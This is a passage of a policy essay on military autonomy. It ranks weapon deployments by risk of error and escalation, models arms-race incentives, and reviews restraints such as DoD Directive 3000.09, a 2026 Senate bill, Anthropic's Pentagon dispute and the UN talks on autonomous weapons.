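Michael's other example of harmless autonomy was a laser that shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. Few people would object if only enemy drones flew there, but friendly drones may fly there too. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone struck Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. The defenders did not fire, and three soldiers died. An automatic laser might have saved them, or it might have shot down the friendly drone and missed the hostile one. Air defense over mixed traffic scores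 8 because the system has to tell similar objects apart in about a minute, and either kind of error can kill.

Institutions can push crews toward one kind of error. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the base detected them but nobody there had the authority to act. The Pentagon has since put strong pressure on officials to act. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth told officials in November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". This makes hesitation visible to superiors, which could be useful after Langley and Tower 22. It could also discourage officers from waiting when they have a good reason to, such as an unidentified light aircraft.

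Drones that choose their own targets at an active front have the same total for different reasons. The setting changes constantly, and a drone without a radio can't be called back. But one drone usually carries a small warhead, as in Zaporizhzhia, and the two countries are already at war, so one more strike is unlikely to convince either government that a new and larger conflict has started. The same drone would be more dangerous on a tense border in peacetime, because the sixth question would then matter.

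### Lower than a reader might expect

Nuclear early warning can contribute to the worst outcome on the list, but three other uses have higher totals, mainly because a warning system does not fire anything. People still have to decide how to respond to an alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

Horowitz and colleagues also thought in 2019 that cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be early adopters of machine learning for nuclear operations. They knew of no way to stop carefully made false data from fooling a neural network into giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Their expectation was reasonable, but it relies on institutions staying cautious rather than on a safeguard built into the machine. If a government connected a warning system directly to its missiles, the decision window and recall would both rate a 2, bringing the total to 11, the same as boost-phase missile defense.

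Ship self-defense scores low on risk even though it is among the most automated kinds of combat. Crews have very little time to decide, but engineers built these systems to stop a missile skimming toward a warship. In the Red Sea, US warships defeated hundreds of Houthi drones. Gopalaswamy and Dant object to the cost of that campaign, in which interceptors cost a hundred times more than their targets. The low score applies only to defense against something already coming at the ship, so it excludes the Vincennes case. Whatever its crew believed, the Vincennes was doing air defense over mixed civilian and military traffic when it fired on a climbing airliner.

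Logistics software raises the risk least. An Army officer told the 2025 missile defense symposium that a launcher should count its own shots and request more ammunition automatically, instead of waiting for a sergeant to ask. If the count is wrong, a truck arrives late or with the wrong load, and someone can usually send another. People could still die if a unit ran out of ammunition in battle, but an opponent has no reason to retaliate for the error.

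The low score for target-list tools (5) may be the most surprising, because the worst known error of the Iran campaign, the Minab strike, came from faulty target data. They score low because planners usually have days to check a target and no enemy machine is reacting to the list. The Minab strike happened despite these conditions, which made it easier to prevent than most errors in the table.

### Likely deaths and unlikely wars

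The totals describe one use of a system and leave out how often armed forces use it. Including frequency changes the ranking. If the aim is to reduce deaths likely in the next few years, target-list tools and front-line drones belong at the top, followed by air defense. Armed forces already use target-list tools on a large scale, as in Iran, and even a low error rate kills civilians repeatedly when a force carries out thousands of strikes. Boost-phase missile defense would be near the bottom because no boost-phase interceptor is in service yet.

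Someone mainly worried about war between nuclear powers could triple the weight of the last of the six questions. Missile defense would then score 15 points, automated cyber response 14, early warning 13 and armed patrols 12. Air defense and front-line drones would stay at 8. Target-list tools would score 7, because a fast conventional campaign can create nuclear pressure.

Specialists disagree in much the same way. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the use of AI in nuclear command and control the gravest risk, and says its use in early warning and missile defense could also lead to a miscalculation. Horowitz and colleagues think the effect depends on the application. Human rights groups are more concerned about civilians who are already dying.

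Clarke and Whittlestone are mostly concerned with global catastrophes. They find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons cause one directly, but they think the spread of such weapons still raises the risk. They imagine automated border patrols accidentally firing on each other and the conflict escalating, possibly to nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, a patrol boat that kills three sailors might start a much larger conflict, while the same number of deaths from a front-line drone would be tragic but limited in their wider effects.

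Specialists disagree even about whether missile defense is harmful on balance. Lamb believes a boost-phase shield would make crises faster and more likely to end in nuclear war. Gopalaswamy and Dant think only an orbital layer can engage missiles early enough. The Congressional Budget Office considers the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how an adversary perceives and responds to the shield, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The six questions cover only errors, so they leave out the millions of lives a shield could save by stopping one real missile.

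Nobody knows how much a given deployment raises the chance of nuclear war, but even a very small increase could matter as much as deadly errors in fast targeting. Suppose fast targeting causes one error a year as deadly as Minab, where Airwars has named 157 of the dead. If a nuclear war would kill ten million people, a deployment that raised the yearly chance of such a war by one in 64,000 would cause the same number of deaths on average. If the war would kill 100 million, an increase of one in 640,000 would be enough.

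We can't tell from history whether any deployment has an effect of that size. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. If the yearly chance of use had been constant over those 77 years, we could rule out only a chance above about 4 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence.

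## Whether rules and design can slow the pace

Armed patrols that shadow each other and interceptors that fire within seconds endanger the countries that own them, so governments have selfish reasons to slow them down. The fifth premise is that rivalry discourages each side from doing so. How true this is depends on what a state gains by being faster than its rival.

### Two kinds of race

In a simple model, two rival states can each hold back, by keeping people in control of the pace of combat, or speed up, by automating more of it. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The other state faces the same payoffs.

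| Outcome for one state | If speed wins wars | If speed mainly adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It speeds up alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both speed up | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

If speed wins wars, a state does better by speeding up, whether or not its rival does. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival speeds up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states speed up and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

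If speed mainly adds danger, each state does best to hold back when its rival does, and two states that trust each other can keep their payoffs of 4 without anyone to enforce restraint. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A state that expects its rival to speed up should still speed up. With these payoffs, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so too. If being slow alone could mean losing a fleet, and the payoff for it was therefore −7 instead of 1, the state would need to be more than 90 percent sure. Ships and missiles that can survive a surprise attack therefore make restraint easier, because their owner has less to lose if it is wrong about its rival.

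Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if two states deal with each other for years and each punishes cheating by speeding up for good. If each state values each year 80 percent as much as the one before, cheating leaves a state worse off when its rival discovers it within three years, but better off when discovery takes four. States can count warships by satellite well within that time. An autonomy setting is much harder to observe, since the same drone can fly with or without a supervising operator, and a government could keep a change secret until a war began.

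### The push in Washington

The United States is acting as if speed wins wars. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", or AI that does not behave quite as intended. He also ordered officials to write terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In July he created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

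On September 30 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs US forces in a region or a field of operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of November 30 set the timetable (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials had until December 4 to send guidance to the forces and instruct the services on robotics careers, and have until December 31 to consult Congress about the command's powers. They are to send President Trump their choice of commander by January 7, and the command should reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs a law, but if Congress does not pass one in time, the memo's two signatories wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate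 available authorities as necessary."

Much of this concerns how fast the Pentagon buys drones, not how fast it fights with them. In the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", so that the enemy spends more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. A military could own a million drones and still have a person approve every attack, but in practice it would soon run short of people to do the approving. The quickest remedy would be to let the drones do more on their own.

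The American push for speed is not good evidence that speed wins wars, because two states that distrust each other will race whether or not it does. Better evidence comes from what governments do when mutual restraint seems possible. The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly committed to leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, which suggests they see more danger than advantage in automating it. They have made no comparable promise about conventional weapons.

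Whether rules and design can slow the pace probably depends on the weapon. An army has little reason to give up a front-line drone that finds its own targets, because the drone is useful and its mistakes mostly kill other people. But when two countries' automated patrols sail side by side, a false alarm on either could sink ships on both sides, so both have a reason to accept limits. Agreements therefore have the best chance for several of the deployments most likely to start a wider war, if governments recognize the danger. Emil Michael's confidence about automatic interception in space suggests that they may not.

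### Limits on area, time and targets

The simplest way to restrain an autonomous weapon is to limit where it may search, for how long, and for what. It then encounters fewer harmless things that it could mistake for targets. If a square kilometer contains 40 civilian vehicles and a drone has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 33 percent chance of flagging at least one. If it may search 25 square kilometers with the same traffic density, it will wrongly flag about ten. A short time limit also reduces errors, because fewer vehicles drive into the area during the search. Tight limits also make the drone more likely to encounter only conditions its makers tested.

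Confining a drone to a small area can let real targets escape. Tanks moving at 30 kilometers an hour can be ten kilometers away 20 minutes after a scout sees them, so a drone confined to one square kilometer may find nothing. Limits on target type can also let targets escape. If drones may attack tanks but not trucks, the enemy will put its ammunition in trucks. The limits can also be too loose to protect anyone, as with the drones in Zaporizhzhia, whose makers may well have thought of fuel tanks as a narrow and military category.

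### Delay, and when it loses the ship

A rule can also require a pause or a second opinion once an attack crosses some threshold. This has little downside for planned strikes. A commander could require a fresh source for any target whose file is more than a year old, which might have saved the children in Minab. A commander could also cap the number of targets each reviewer may approve, so that the pace of combat could rise only as fast as the number of reviewers. With a cap of one target every half hour, a force that wanted to strike 1,000 targets every day would need the 63 reviewers calculated earlier.

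Delaying a defensive weapon can kill the people the delay is meant to protect. In the earlier example of missiles approaching a ship, the crew had 52 seconds to decide about the slower missile and seven about the faster one. A compulsory 30-second pause would still leave them time to respond to the slower missile, but they would lose their chance to stop the faster one.

Whether a delay saves lives on average depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. The table assumes that a mistaken shot would destroy an airliner carrying 290 people, as the *Vincennes* did, and that a delay would prevent half of such mistakes.

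| What the delay puts at risk | Chance of losing it to a real attack because of the delay | Delay saves lives if the chance of a real attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ship with a crew of 300 | 1 in 5 | 71% |
| Ship with a crew of 300 | Certain | 33% |
| City where 100,000 would die | 1 in 5 | 0.7% |

A delay makes sense on a peacetime patrol, where most alarms are false. It seems unjustifiable when defending a city, unless a mistaken shot could start a war. If the shot had a 1 percent chance of starting a war that would kill ten million people, the threshold in the last row would rise from 0.7 percent to 71 percent. Disagreements about Golden Dome may be mainly about that probability, which nobody knows how to estimate.

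A pause also has to apply to both sides to end an exchange of fire, as the trading halt in the 2010 flash crash applied to both buyers and sellers.

### Calling a weapon back

Being able to recall a weapon lets someone correct a mistake after launch. Recall needs a working communications link, which the enemy will try to break, so designers have to choose what the weapon does when the link fails. It could return, land, destroy itself or carry on with the attack.

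The safe choice for an attack drone that loses its link is to abort, but then the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If jamming cuts off six drones in ten and all six abort, the army needs two and a half times as many drones for the same number of attacks. A rich army with cheap drones might accept that, but a small one that is losing ground probably would not. This is partly why both sides in Ukraine want drones that can finish an attack without a link. The recall channel is also a weakness, because an enemy who learns to forge the recall command can send a whole swarm home.

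A ship's defenses cannot safely shut down when a missile is on its way. The better fallback is to return control to the crew, but this works only if the crew has practiced doing the job by hand. The Patriot operators whose skills atrophied before 2003 would have been poorly prepared to take over.

### Testing again after every change

Testing a system where it will be used directly undercuts the third premise, because the setting is then no longer new, but it takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a serious error, which takes a month at 100 encounters a day.

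The result also applies only to the version of the software they tested. If developers update it every week, as they can in Ukraine, the results of a month-long trial will be out of date before the trial ends. Testers can save time by using simulations and repeating only the tests that an update might affect, but a simulation includes only the surprises its designers thought of.

Soldiers may also die for lack of a better jamming-resistant drone if testing delays it by a month. Testing is easier to defend for a weapon that will spend years on peacetime patrol, where a month's delay does little harm and an untested reaction could start a fight.

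### Keeping records of what went wrong

Incident records let an organization find out which systems fail, and where, before the same fault causes more deaths, though they don't slow an attack. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. Crews reported near misses with Patriot in 1991, 12 years before the fatal shootdowns. Records also make reviewers accountable, and accountability reduced errors in the experiments on automation bias. They could also settle whether a particular strike used AI.

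A log is easy to keep on a server at headquarters, but one kept on a drone is usually destroyed when the warhead explodes. The drone can transmit the log first, but this can give away the drone's position. If the log survives, the enemy may read it, as Ukrainian investigators did with the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia. People may also hide near misses if reporting one can end a career.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

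The measures so far reduce a state's own errors, while confidence-building measures reduce the chance that a rival misreads one. A call on a hotline, the most familiar example, takes minutes, so it can't interrupt an exchange between machines, but it could affect what officials do next. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India took two days to admit the mistake. A standing promise to report such a launch within the hour would matter much more in a crisis, when Pakistan might not wait two days before responding.

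An agreement on autonomous incidents would set rules for encounters in advance. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a good precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union told their navies how to maneuver near each other and banned simulated attacks on each other's ships. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed something similar for autonomous systems. The two sides could agree on minimum distances, on markings for uncrewed vessels, and on how to identify the owner of a boat like the Lightfish. A rival can see these things, so such an agreement would be easier to check than a promise about software.

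Minimum distances would help most, but navies sail close to each other partly to gather intelligence, and they would have to give up some of it. If losing a drone provokes milder retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg found, marking a craft as uncrewed might also invite an attack. Once states expect each other to report malfunctions, a state can more easily excuse a deliberate probe as a malfunction.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

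The Department of Defense already has rules on several of these points in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who use them. The glossary does not define "appropriate". Other requirements are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. A drone with no radio would have to stop because it couldn't request input.

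Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must review it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.

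A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original review. The military must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. In principle, these rules are a good response to distribution shift, but their effect depends on who decides that a change is substantial and how often the deputy secretary of defense waives the senior review for urgent military need.

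The directive has large gaps. It excludes cyber capabilities, although automated cyber response was among the riskiest uses in the comparison of deployments. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as early warning systems and, on the usual view, Maven. The same exclusion applies when a unit adopts a commercial language model on its own, which is one of the four routes into combat that Kreps describes.

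The directive exempts some of the weapons it covers from senior review. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target equipment rather than people. This exemption is sensible for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it also extends to supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If an American drone boat and a foreign one fired on each other in self-defense, they could start the sort of exchange that Altmann and Sauer fear, and the American boat might never have needed approval from the three officials.

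Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the directive and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also cited a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the 2012 version. When campaigners asked in 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Without records, outsiders can't tell whether the review deterred developers from proposing risky weapons or whether developers designed around it.

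### The Senate committee's proposal

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive because it is policy, not law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of the directive into law through the annual defense bill. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and clarify it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. Systems would have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended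 behavior and near misses. The bill would bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

Commanders would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The phrase appears in Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which defines it as an ability a human has with respect to a weapon, a stronger requirement than naming someone to blame afterward. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee used substantial parts of Kelly's bill, but that the committee's text mostly follows a bill from two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

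None of this would slow the Pentagon much. The committee also urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology and backed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association describes the command as mandatory, while Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the bill permits but does not require it.

The testing provisions have a more immediate problem, which is funding. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But in its latest budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. If the cut went through, the office would have more systems to examine and much less money, so it would probably have to test fewer of them or rely more on the developers' own results.

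The bill was not yet law on December 8, 2026, when the committee's leaders released a negotiated text. That text draws on the committee's bill and the version the House passed on July 22, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The House released its own text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled everything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones. The June provisions on human control will bind the Pentagon only if Congress passes, and the president signs, a version that includes them.

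### A supplier's attempt

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the Senate proposal to a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude. The company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September in a two-to-one vote, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

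A supplier can act faster than a legislature, and it may know better than its customer where the model fails. But its limits last only while the customer can't buy from someone else, and the Pentagon moved to replace Claude. People can also fairly object to a company deciding how an elected government may fight. The Senate draft would have avoided that objection by writing some limits into law, including a ban on using the technology to monitor or target individuals in the United States.

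### The UN talks

A national law doesn't bind rivals, so it leaves their incentives unchanged. For rules that would bind rivals too, governments have mainly looked to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members make decisions by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons.

The talks in Geneva ended on November 21 without a commitment to binding rules. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia had blocked formal negotiations, Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The new mandate again requires consensus, and its outcome may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After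 Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a treaty and wanted members to negotiate one within a year. More than 100 states favored new law of some kind. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could take a more pessimistic view. Campaigners accused the United States as well as Russia of blocking stronger language.

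Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, with a human able to intervene in time. Under these rules, a ship could keep its missile defenses, but a drone that hunts soldiers would be illegal.

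Opponents of a ban argue that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The United States has also long maintained that automation can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. China has taken a position between the two camps, supporting a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defining them very narrowly. One of its conditions is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so the ban would cover almost no weapon that can be switched off.

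The argument from existing law is reasonable for protecting civilians, though it relies on armies to apply that law to machines. It does not address escalation. Two swarms that attack only each other's drones may break no rule on protecting civilians and still start a war. Most of the treaty proposals have a similar weakness because they concentrate on who or what a weapon may attack. The proposed limits on area and duration would help, but an agreement on distances and notifications might do more for stability, and it would need only the few states whose forces meet.

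Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum and negotiate among themselves, as other governments did with the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines. That treaty made the mines much less acceptable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. They had complied with the ban for years while Russia stayed outside it, but now thought this had become too dangerous.
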